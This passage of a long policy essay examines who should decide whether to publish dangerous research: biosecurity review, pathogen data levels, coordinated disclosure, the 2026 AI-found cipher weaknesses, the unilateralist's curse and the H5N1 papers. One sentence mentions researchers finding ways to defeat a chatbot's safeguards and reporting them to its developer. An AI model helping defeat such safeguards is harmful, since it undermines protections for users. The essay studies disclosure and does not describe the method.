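The proposal shares several weaknesses of DURC, as Hanke and colleagues acknowledge. Experts can disagree about what they "reasonably anticipate", especially when the model doesn't exist yet. At a university, the lead researcher would have to report the project, even though this might delay it or endanger its funding. Few people understand AI, biosecurity and national security well enough to act as reviewers. To make decisions more consistent, Hanke and colleagues suggest having at least two people review each case independently and keeping an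 anonymised register of outcomes, so that reviewers can compare new projects with earlier ones. Under the proposal, reviews would be voluntary at first and become compulsory only if they prove useful.

They don't think the method suits general-purpose AI nearly as well. A general model can become able to help with weapons without anyone intending it, so its developers can't list its dangerous capabilities in a grant application. Large biological models trained for many purposes have a milder form of the same problem.

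### A board for pathogen data

Another approach is to control the data used to train biological models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts such data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The vast majority would be at level 0, with no restrictions.

| Level | What the data could help a model learn | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | None, or optional monitoring |
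| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics among animals | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence in viruses that could infect people | Approval of each use |
| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than natural strains | Screening in advance |

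At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use this arrangement for patient records, though not for training very large AI models.

Some experiments support the assumption that data matter. ESM3, a protein model, performed noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses when developers removed viral proteins from its training data. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect complex organisms out of its training data, and the model was poor at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses. But another team, which included several of the people behind the data proposal, later recovered some of the missing ability by training Evo 2 further on human viruses. Chan and colleagues report that the team used data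 from 110 viruses and that the resulting model had a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

That result supports the assumption but also shows its limits, since the team could restore the ability with data it already had. Bloomfield and colleagues would regulate only newly created data, so their system could not prevent this. They expect the most dangerous capabilities to require detailed measurements of how mutations change a virus's behaviour, which are expensive to collect. They admit they would have to revise the levels if models could learn enough from ordinary genetic sequences. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone.

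The rules would come from a new Pathogen Data Board, made up of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Bloomfield and colleagues designed it to correct what they see as faults in American research oversight:

- DURC policies asked scientists to make vague predictions, so the board would write objective rules based on the type of virus, the traits under study and the amount of data.
- Funding agencies and universities have judged work in which they have an interest, so the board would be independent of them.
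- Scientists have waited months for access to restricted genetic data and had little chance to appeal, so they would get a guaranteed deadline and an independent appeal.
- Most earlier rules applied only to people with government grants, so Congress would extend these to every scientist.

A researcher would classify a dataset before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification. The board would review a smaller group of more worrying experiments. During a serious outbreak, officials would lift the restrictions on data about the germ responsible, because rapid sharing could save lives.

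The review here covers datasets rather than experiments or models. A laboratory might measure thousands of mutations safely, without making a dangerous virus, and still produce a dataset that could train a model to design one. DURC reviewers could have treated such a dataset as hazardous knowledge, but they would have had to predict its uses. Under the new levels, they would mostly need to check its contents.

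The board's independence and its power over private companies would address two of the weaknesses that Grinbaum and Adomaitis admitted in their plan. The board is still a proposal and requires legislation. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that NIH could issue a first version for its own grantees if Congress is slow, and they say the system will work in the long run only if other countries with major biological laboratories adopt similar rules.

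### The computational exemption

The American government chose a lighter approach in July 2026. Its 2024 policy had recommended voluntary review of computer models that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous pathogen. According to ASPR, the new policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if scientists use it to design novel biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern to the government.

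Suppose a university team trains a model to predict how a flu virus could escape a vaccine. The policy allows federal funding for this work. If the team then applies for funding to make one of the predicted viruses, the application falls under the rules for DGOF or potential DGOF research, and the government may refuse it.

There is a reasonable argument for limiting review to laboratory work. A design on a computer can't infect anyone, and models that predict viral evolution also help scientists prepare vaccines. Officials can concentrate on the point where a design becomes a physical organism. Leaders of AI companies have supported controls at that point. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that in June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening of synthetic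 DNA orders.

But one team can design a virus and another can make it. If the first team publishes the design or the model, someone without a federal grant can do the laboratory work. The exemption is therefore weakest when the danger comes from a reader, which is the case that matters most for publication.

The White House science office is to convene an interagency group to monitor developments that involve both AI and biology. Nextgov describes it as an oversight body that will review how people use and develop the technology. The policy itself assigns it only monitoring and gives it no power to examine a project or delay a paper. A separate group will consider further measures for risky research in general, including privately funded work. Either group could eventually recommend rules for biological AI, but for now the policy provides no federal reviewer for a scientist who wants to publish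 a model.

### Reviews that AI researchers have tried

AI researchers have also tested review on their own work, usually considering a much wider range of harms. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, required applicants to one of the university's AI grant programmes to describe how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. They could not receive the grant until they had completed the process with a faculty panel.

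The panel considered 41 proposals in the first year, and dual use was among the problems it raised most often. When the organisers surveyed participants, 58 percent said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Dependence on the grants may have made their answers more favourable, and the survey could not measure whether the review prevented harm. The responses do suggest that a university can attach conditions to AI grants without strong opposition from researchers.

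In 2020 the NeurIPS conference began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader effects of their work on society, both good and bad. A year later it replaced the statement with checklist questions, and reviewers could refer worrying papers to separate ethics reviewers. The checklist and the ethics review were still in use in 2025. A conference can refuse a paper, but by then the work is complete, and the authors may already have posted it online.

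Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, has issued six recommendations on responsible publication for individual researchers, the leaders of research organisations, and conferences and journals. The project behind them also considered whether organisations should review their own papers before publication, with a quick route for low-risk work. It suggested a pool of outside advisers, including security experts, social scientists and science-fiction writers, who would sign confidentiality agreements.

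Because a public discussion of risks might give criminals ideas, the project also considered whether authors could submit that discussion privately with their paper. This would deal with what Bostrom calls an attention hazard while still making authors think about misuse.

Partnership on AI can't compel anyone to follow such schemes, and it gives several examples of why they fail if only some people do. A company that delays a release to make it safer may give a competitor time to launch a similar system. A conference that requires public data may reject a paper that withholds its data for safety. A young researcher may prefer an employer with no review process, because publishing freely helps their career. Companies can also use responsible publication as an excuse to protect their commercial secrets.

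### What biology had and AI lacks

American biologists accepted review partly because the government paid for so much of their work. Companies pay for most of the research on leading AI models, so the threat of losing a federal grant means little to them. Stanford's method has the same limitation, since it reached only people who wanted the university's money. A law that applied to everyone, such as the one Bloomfield and colleagues want for pathogen data, would solve this problem, but it would give the state more direct control over research than DURC policy did.

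AI research also started without an equivalent of the biosafety committees that could take on dual-use review in biology. University ethics boards are a poor substitute because they focus on human participants, whom many AI projects don't have. An AI company can create its own committee, but the members would work for the company that wants to release the product.

Governments or companies could supply the money and committees, but the close connection between a biological experiment and a particular harm is harder to reproduce in AI research. A reviewer of a biology experiment can ask what a mutation will do to a virus. A method that halves the cost of training a language model helps translators, drug designers and criminals alike, and most of them would need to do much more work before it affected anyone else.

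DURC covered only results that someone could directly misapply, so a committee that kept this definition would probably approve the training method. Grinbaum and Adomaitis's fifth criterion would cover both the method and the translation model for cheap phones. Approval may be sensible if the fear is misuse, because the method gives a criminal little specific help, but people who fear acceleration would want to keep it private. All five of Conjecture's presumed infohazards concern ways to train neural networks faster, and a DURC committee would have had no clear reason to stop any of them.

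## The case for openness and coordinated disclosure

The people who wrote DURC policy and those who worry about infohazards disagree about which results are dangerous, but they agree that some should stay private. Many AI researchers instead assume that open publication makes a technology safer, and think that anyone who wants to withhold a result should have to justify it. Computer-security researchers developed a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells those who can fix it before publishing the details.

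### The argument for openness

Arthur Kantrowitz, the physicist whom Bostrom quotes on the attractions of secrecy, made the general case for openness in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), an essay about military technology in the Cold War. The title echoes Niels Bohr, who thought openness should be a democracy's best weapon. Kantrowitz borrowed Karl Popper's account of science as trial and the elimination of error, and argued that secrecy harms both. Fewer people can propose ideas to a secret project, and its mistakes last longer because outsiders who could make their names by exposing them never see the work. Soares's closed team at MIRI, for example, learned of many problems only when it consulted Buck Shlegeris.

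Defenders of openness also point out that honest people greatly outnumber criminals. If a thousand engineers read about a flaw in a program, one of them can write a fix that protects everyone who installs it. The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla organised in 2023, applies this reasoning to AI models and calls openness "an antidote, not a poison". Its signatories, who include the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, concede that people can abuse open models, but argue that the same is true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny has repeatedly made technology safer.

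The signatories also feared that the wrong rules would concentrate power in a few companies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They oppose what they call nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands, partly because a society that relies on a handful of models is fragile. If one fails, everything built on it fails too. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by using AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them.

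Finally, advocates of openness give little weight to claims of danger that nobody can check. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) how much risk an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. They found that existing research was insufficient to answer this for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. A government that restricted models on such evidence would certainly lose some of the benefits of openness without knowing how much danger it was avoiding.

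This last argument has weakened since 2024. Bengio and colleagues cite a recent biological trial that found substantial uplift, which is the kind of evidence Kapoor and Bommasani's group found missing. Demanding such evidence is still reasonable, but anyone who ignored every claim outsiders can't check would also ignore true warnings whose proof is dangerous.

The argument from numbers depends on whether the honest majority can use the information to prevent harm, as engineers do when they repair a flawed program. People who read a smallpox sequence can't use it to make themselves immune. Kantrowitz's argument has a similar limit, since it works best when people can survive a mistake long enough to correct it.

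### Report, wait, publish

Security researchers spent years arguing about whether to publish flaws at once. Those who did so often complained that companies ignored private reports, while companies complained that publication armed criminals. Coordinated disclosure gives each side part of what it wants:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company or volunteers who maintain the product.
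2. They confirm it and prepare a repair, while the finder keeps quiet until an agreed date.
3. They release the repair and tell users to install it.
4. The finder publishes the details, usually even if the maintainers have missed the deadline.

Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used products, normally gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If they release a fix in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install it. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps when a flaw affects many companies, allows 45 days by default.

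The deadline is essential because it gives the maintainers a reason to hurry and ensures that other researchers eventually learn from the flaw. It also limits how much anyone has to trust the finder, because the public will be able to check the finder's claims within months. In 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of each report, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, while withholding the technical details.

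Even a short announcement of a flaw can help others work out what it is. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. He arranged for many companies to release repairs on the same day and asked other experts not to speculate for a month. One of them publicly guessed the flaw within two weeks. Most of the repairs were ready by then, so the plan still achieved a great deal, but it depended on having a repair to release.

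### Flaws without a repair

Coordinated disclosure assumes that whoever finds a problem can identify someone to tell, and that this person can fix it. Both assumptions are true for most software, but they may not be true for other kinds of research.

| Finding | Who could fix it | What the fix would be |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Its maintainers | An update, often within weeks |
| The genetic sequence of a dangerous pathogen | Nobody directly; vaccine makers and DNA suppliers can reduce the risk | A vaccine or treatment, or screening of DNA orders |
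| A cheaper way to train powerful AI | Nobody | None, because the method works as intended |
| A weakness in a cipher | Standards bodies, software companies and everyone who uses it | A different cipher, perhaps after years of replacement |

A pathogen sequence fails the test in most cases. A vaccine may take years to develop and distribute, so a 90-day deadline would mean publishing long before the public was safe. Some biological findings do pass. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that many went undetected by the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Before publishing, they told the suppliers and helped improve the software. An outside organisation controls access to the most sensitive details. Coordinated disclosure worked in this case because the flaw was in software, which could be improved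 before the paper came out.

Coordinated disclosure suits many findings about the misuse of existing AI systems but hardly any about how to build stronger ones. If researchers find a way to defeat a particular chatbot's safeguards, they can tell the chatbot's developer, who can block it before they publish. Coordinated disclosure does not work at all for a cheaper training method. Researchers who fear that the method would accelerate AI development have no victim to warn, and the people who know most about its uses are the rival developers they want to keep it from. Delaying publication may gain time, but there is no flaw to repair in that time.

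A weakness in a cipher is the hardest case to classify. A good replacement may exist, but thousands of organisations have to install it, and some equipment may be too old to change. Replacing the cipher also can't protect messages that an attacker has already copied and may decrypt later. In late 2026 AI companies found weaknesses in ciphers and had to decide what to publish.

### The lattice papers

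Cryptography protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could solve the problems behind the most common current systems. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore approved replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

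Anthropic was already using its Claude models to test such systems. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both without endangering users.

The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) how outsiders could check such claims. Anyone could run the HAWK attack for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to verify because it only made an existing kind of attack faster. A computer can check a formal proof, but human experts often still have to check that it proves the right statement.

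Green also welcomed the timing (quoted in Willison, 2026) because the world is choosing new cryptographic systems, which makes this a good moment to discover which are weak. Green added that those that survive public attack will deserve more confidence. This reasoning applies Kantrowitz's argument about error to ciphers.

The next results concerned systems that people do use. Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). Rumours soon spread, and *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of speculation, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, one of the most common encryption systems. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported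 on 29 November that 21 cryptographers from universities and industry had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which advises on how to disclose a break and whom to tell.

Anthropic published four papers the next day. One described a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. The other three gave people more reason to trust a slower, less structured form of lattice cryptography. Anthropic also released mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

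CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on the same day. The group called the amount of computation the attack requires "galactic". The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the weakest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need much less computation, but still far more than anyone can perform. The new attack matters because, if designers enlarged the standards in a certain way, security against quantum computers would improve much more slowly than experts had believed. CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon but did not know whether they could make it practical.

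The cryptographers advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum systems, choose the highest security level they could support, and combine systems that rely on different mathematics. They also asked AI companies to reveal what else they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. Details of failed attacks give criminals little help but help everyone else decide which cipher to trust, and outsiders can't learn about these attacks unless the companies publish them.

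Anthropic's handling of the lattice papers closely resembled coordinated disclosure. Experts had two weeks to study the drafts, and the public received a sober assessment along with the papers. However, the delay gave the false rumours about RSA time to spread before the facts were published.

### The findings that stayed secret

Two days later, on 2 December, the government announced a different set of discoveries. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes a joint statement from the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, the White House cyber office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive American networks. The three bodies said AI companies had privately told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, and added that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the most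 sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum systems. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, endorsed the call.

On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, corrected the widespread assumption that the warning referred to the lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he confirmed the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms. He declined to name them and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the weaknesses and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

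Investors were less confident. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Even security experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was. A US official said that "people don't need to hoard food".

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates. They repeated that the public faced no immediate threat and that the post-quantum standards did not share the weaknesses.

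The two companies also announced that they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, instead of several years later. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The government had apparently wanted more than secrecy. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team in contact with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause, but says it is unclear whether all of them did. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. By VandeHei's account, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence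 officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. Bostrom's argument about a country whose lead in weapons technology leaks to others supports this fear, since a method that nobody has developed can't leak.

### How far December followed the security model

The companies followed the first steps of coordinated disclosure by telling a body that could warn the owners of vulnerable systems and by giving those owners time to act. Their secrecy was also easier to defend than it would be for a typical software flaw, because of how the problem is fixed. A programmer usually has to know what is wrong with a program to repair it, but a bank can replace an old cipher without knowing exactly how someone might break it. The replacements already existed, and organisations were supposed to install them anyway.

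But the companies have not set a date for publishing the details. Their 2027 deadline applies only to their own systems. Britain still expects its highest-priority systems to migrate by the end of 2030, and some users will be slower. Waiting for everyone may take many years, and slow users have no fixed publication date to prepare for. According to VandeHei, private talks had gone on since the summer, so Project Zero's usual 90 days may have passed before the public heard anything. Ninety days would be too short to replace a cipher across the internet, but the companies could have chosen a longer deadline.

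The NSA is also an awkward choice of recipient. A software company that learns of a flaw in its product usually wants to fix it. The NSA wants to protect American networks, but it also spies on foreign ones and could use a weakness that others have not yet fixed. There is no evidence that it has done so here, and it publicly advised abandoning vulnerable systems quickly. Even so, an ordinary user may reasonably prefer that a second recipient with no interest in breaking codes also know the details.

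Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, makes a stronger complaint in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). NIST is responsible for civilian standards, yet by 4 December it had published only one brief statement, with no technical details. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. Soghoian understands that the experts who know more have promised to keep silent and could lose access to further information if they speak. Everyone else has to work from fragments that may be misleading.

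Outsiders can't test the December findings as they could test the attack on HAWK, but they have some reason to believe them, since two competing companies reached them separately and a British official has called them valid. Still, the officials learned of the findings through classified channels, and nobody outside can judge which users are most at risk. The wiser course is to act on the warning while still pressing for a publication date, because moving to post-quantum cryptography is worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. A strict advocate of openness would give the warning little weight and so be slow to replace a cipher that may be weak.

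### Goldwasser on disclosure and discovery

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, wrote a response before the joint statement appeared, titled *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She distinguishes careful disclosure from slowing down discovery. She supports responsible disclosure, particularly when people need time to assess a cryptographic break and prepare a fix, and wants AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers to cooperate more closely. But she opposes slowing legitimate research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

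Her argument follows a long tradition in cryptography, where experts trust a cipher because many skilled people have tried and failed to break it. Pausing those attempts would leave them less sure which systems are safe. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. But her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and Green had made a similar case in July.

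Anthropic and OpenAI cite her essay in support of continuing to test their models. This is fair, since she accepts delays in disclosure, but her reasoning also gives them a reason to publish eventually. If rivals can make the same discoveries, withholding the method protects users only for a limited time, and the companies themselves note that there are also laboratories outside the United States.

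The distinction between discovery and disclosure is less helpful to someone who worries about acceleration. Goldwasser can separate the two because defenders benefit when a trusted colleague finds a weakness first. Discovering a cheaper way to train powerful AI gives defenders no such benefit, so her case for continuing cryptographic research doesn't apply to capabilities research.

### The NSA's review of papers in the 1980s

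The NSA had tried to influence cryptography papers once before. In the 1970s academics began to publish serious work on codes, which had mostly been a government subject. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineers' society that publishing such work might break arms-export rules. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, then withdrew the order after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with the universities. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a study group of academics and an NSA representative.

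In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication. The agency would reply promptly, and if it wanted an author to remove or delay something, it would explain why as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could turn to a five-person committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only advise, and the author would remain free to publish.

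Davida, a member of the study group, dissented. He thought that private companies and citizens needed strong cryptography and that restraints would hold back the research that could provide it.

Some researchers submitted papers, and the NSA objected to few of them. Others never took part. The government did not make the review compulsory, and it lost importance as academic cryptography grew and researchers in other countries published freely. By 1989, a request to withhold a paper could achieve little. That year, Xerox gave the NSA a paper on fast encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and withheld it when the agency objected. But a copy had already gone to reviewers. It reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet.

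Many academics probably tolerated the review in the 1980s because it required so little of them. It also dealt mostly with new codes and general theory, so it is little evidence of whether a similar arrangement could keep a working attack on a cipher in use from spreading. Such an attack would have put many more people at immediate risk, and its author might have been more willing to wait to publish.

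The 2026 consultations were also cooperative, as far as anyone has revealed, but the NSA reportedly asked companies to stop the research, which goes further than its 1981 request to see finished papers. Academic authors in 1981 also knew the procedure in advance and could ask a committee with outside members for its opinion. Neither the NSA nor the companies appear to have published comparable rules for the 2026 consultations.

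## Who should decide?

When informed people disagree about whether a result is dangerous, its publication depends on who makes the final decision. Under the NSA's 1981 scheme, a cryptographer who disagreed with the agency could still publish. Other arrangements give the final decision to the author's employer, an independent body or the government.

### From the individual scientist to the government

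In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2007) compare five options for who should decide in biology, from the least to the most restrictive. They treat the decision to do an experiment separately from the decision to publish it.

| Option | Who decides whether to do the work | Who decides whether to publish | Closest arrangement for dangerous results |
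|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Individual autonomy | The researcher | The researcher and the journal's editor | Leake's advice to researchers; coordinated disclosure |
| 2. Institutional control | A university committee, or the company | Authors and editors for university work; otherwise the institution | MIRI and Conjecture |
| 3. Institutional control under stricter government rules | As in option 2 | As in option 2 | The 2014 DURC policy |
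| 4. An independent authority | Local committees, with the authority above them | The same | The proposed Pathogen Data Board |
| 5. Government control | The government | The government | Classified research |

These examples fit the options only loosely. MIRI and Conjecture controlled publication more tightly than option 2 would at a university. The 2014 policy went further than option 3, since NIH had to approve a plan that could specify how the team would report its results. The federal review body planned in 2026 looks like an independent authority but only makes recommendations to the funding agency. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds the vulnerability still decides, although there is a customary deadline.

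Miller and Selgelid reject the first option partly because scientists lack the information they need. The danger of publishing the mousepox experiment depended on whether terrorists could obtain smallpox, for example from old Soviet stocks. Governments classify what they know about this, so neither the virologists nor their editors could have estimated the risk properly. Miller and Selgelid reject the second option because it does not require laboratory licensing, background checks or training. They reject full government control because governments tend to overvalue security, and may want dangerous research to continue in secret.

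They could not choose between options 3 and 4. An independent authority would include scientists, ethicists and security experts with access to classified information, and it could overrule a university's committee. But researchers might avoid a subject, even one that matters for public health, if they could lose the right to publish after years of work.

The choice matters more for AI than for biology because companies do most of the leading AI research, and under option 3 a company still decides what to do with its own findings. Of the options Miller and Selgelid were willing to accept, only an independent authority would take that decision away from the company.

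### The unilateralist's curse

Letting each researcher decide what to publish causes trouble even if all of them are careful and unselfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue that when any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everyone, it takes only one person's misjudgment to cause harm.

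In their model, each person's estimate of the value of publishing a paper is the true value plus a random error, and the person publishes if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the paper is harmful, and each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*.

If ten researchers decide independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly choosing to publish, the chance that at least one of them publishes the paper is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

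If instead any one of the ten can block a paper, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a good paper harmful, the group will suppress 65 percent of good papers. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. Conjecture's rule that every member of a project must agree to make it public also gives each member a veto.

A majority vote of five reviewers avoids both problems, because it is wrong only if at least three of them make the same mistake, which happens less than 1 percent of the time.

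| Rule | Chance that a harmful paper comes out | Chance that a good paper stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of ten can publish | 65% | Almost zero |
| Any one of ten can block | Almost zero | 65% |
| A majority of five decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The chance of publication also depends on how harmful the paper is. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 10 percent error rate means the harm is about 1.3 times the typical error (the standard deviation) in people's estimates. If the harm is twice the typical error, each researcher has only about a 2 percent chance of misjudging the paper, and the chance that at least one of ten publishes it falls to 21 percent. If the harm is three times the typical error, the chance that at least one publishes is about 1 percent. The curse mostly releases papers whose harm is modest compared with people's uncertainty. In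 AI, however, experts disagree so widely about the danger that somebody may judge even a very harmful paper safe.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat was in this position in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

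### Ways to lift the curse

One remedy is for everyone who could publish hazardous information to discuss it first, but the discussion may spread it. Ruthenis's rule of keeping a colleague's secret even when the secret seems harmless makes such discussions safer, but it doesn't help when people make the same discovery separately and never talk.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a remedy that doesn't require the potential publishers to communicate. Each should reason that their decision matters only if everyone else has held back, which suggests that their own estimate of the benefit is too optimistic. They should therefore require a larger expected benefit before publishing. In one version of the model, where the typical error is 1, a person deciding alone should publish if the estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 if two people could publish, and to 1 if four could.

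Few people could do this calculation for a real paper. A simpler rule is to imagine how everyone able to publish would vote, and follow the likely majority. A real vote is better still, but somebody must choose the voters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a line of work too dangerous may never have acquired the ability to do it. In AI, a vote limited to those who could publish a capabilities result would leave out most of the people who avoided capabilities research on principle, as well as the public, who would bear most of the harm.

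Bostrom and colleagues worry most that their advice would have silenced some admirable people. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought he should not leak them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that a fair vote might have included outsiders who would have supported Ellsberg.

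They also accept that deferring to the group makes decisions worse where people are already too reluctant to act alone. They think modern science has little of this reluctance because it rewards originality and being first. That seems right for machine learning as a whole, but less so for a group like MIRI in 2018, where staff needed a specific reason to release anything. Deferring to the group could therefore improve decisions at a large conference but worsen them at a secretive institute.

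### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The result for the committee of five depends on its members making independent errors, but reviewers who trained in the same field, read the same papers and trust the same people will often make the same mistakes.

Suppose each reviewer still has a 10 percent chance of judging a harmful paper safe, but half of that chance comes from a false belief they all share. The belief misleads all of them in 5 percent of cases. In the other 95 percent, each reviewer errs independently, often enough to bring their overall error rate to 10 percent.

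| Source of errors | Any one of ten can publish | A majority of five decides |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 65% | 0.9% |
| Half shared | 45% | 5% |
| All shared | 10% | 10% |

Shared beliefs weaken the curse, because ten people who think alike are less likely to include one who disagrees. But they affect the committee far more, raising its error rate nearly sixfold in the middle case. Adding reviewers hardly helps, since a hundred with the same false belief would still be wrong 5 percent of the time. If the reviewers share all their errors, the committee is no more accurate than one person.

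Nobody has measured how much AI researchers' errors overlap, so the middle row is only an illustration, but there are reasons to expect a lot of overlap. Alignment researchers learn from a small number of writers and mentors, and Kosoy openly preferred to set publication rules with people who shared her assumptions about AI risk. Other machine-learning researchers also share an outlook, including a habit of publishing. A committee drawn wholly from either group would probably repeat that group's mistakes. A reviewer who knows slightly less but makes different mistakes may help more than another expert from the same group.

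### The bird flu papers

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu in 2011 and 2012 is an unusually good test of a review board, because NSABB judged two papers twice and recorded its reasons. The virus rarely infected people, but about 60 percent of those known to have caught it had died. In September 2011, at a meeting on Malta, the virologist Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced that his team had made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had a similar result. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. NIH had funded both projects, and the government asked NSABB whether the results should be published.

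The official statements appear in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members wrote the next month that the recommendation was unanimous and unprecedented in the life sciences. The advice was not binding, but the journals held the papers back, and on 20 January the researchers announced a 60-day pause in related experiments.

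The government wanted to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need, such as those who track outbreaks, but it had no system for doing so. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people, including some directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions under strict security and agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers. Nobody could quickly set up a system to share the details with scattered laboratories while keeping them confidential. Some participants added that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing parts, because the methods were not new. The group preferred full publication, but only after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the research to the public.

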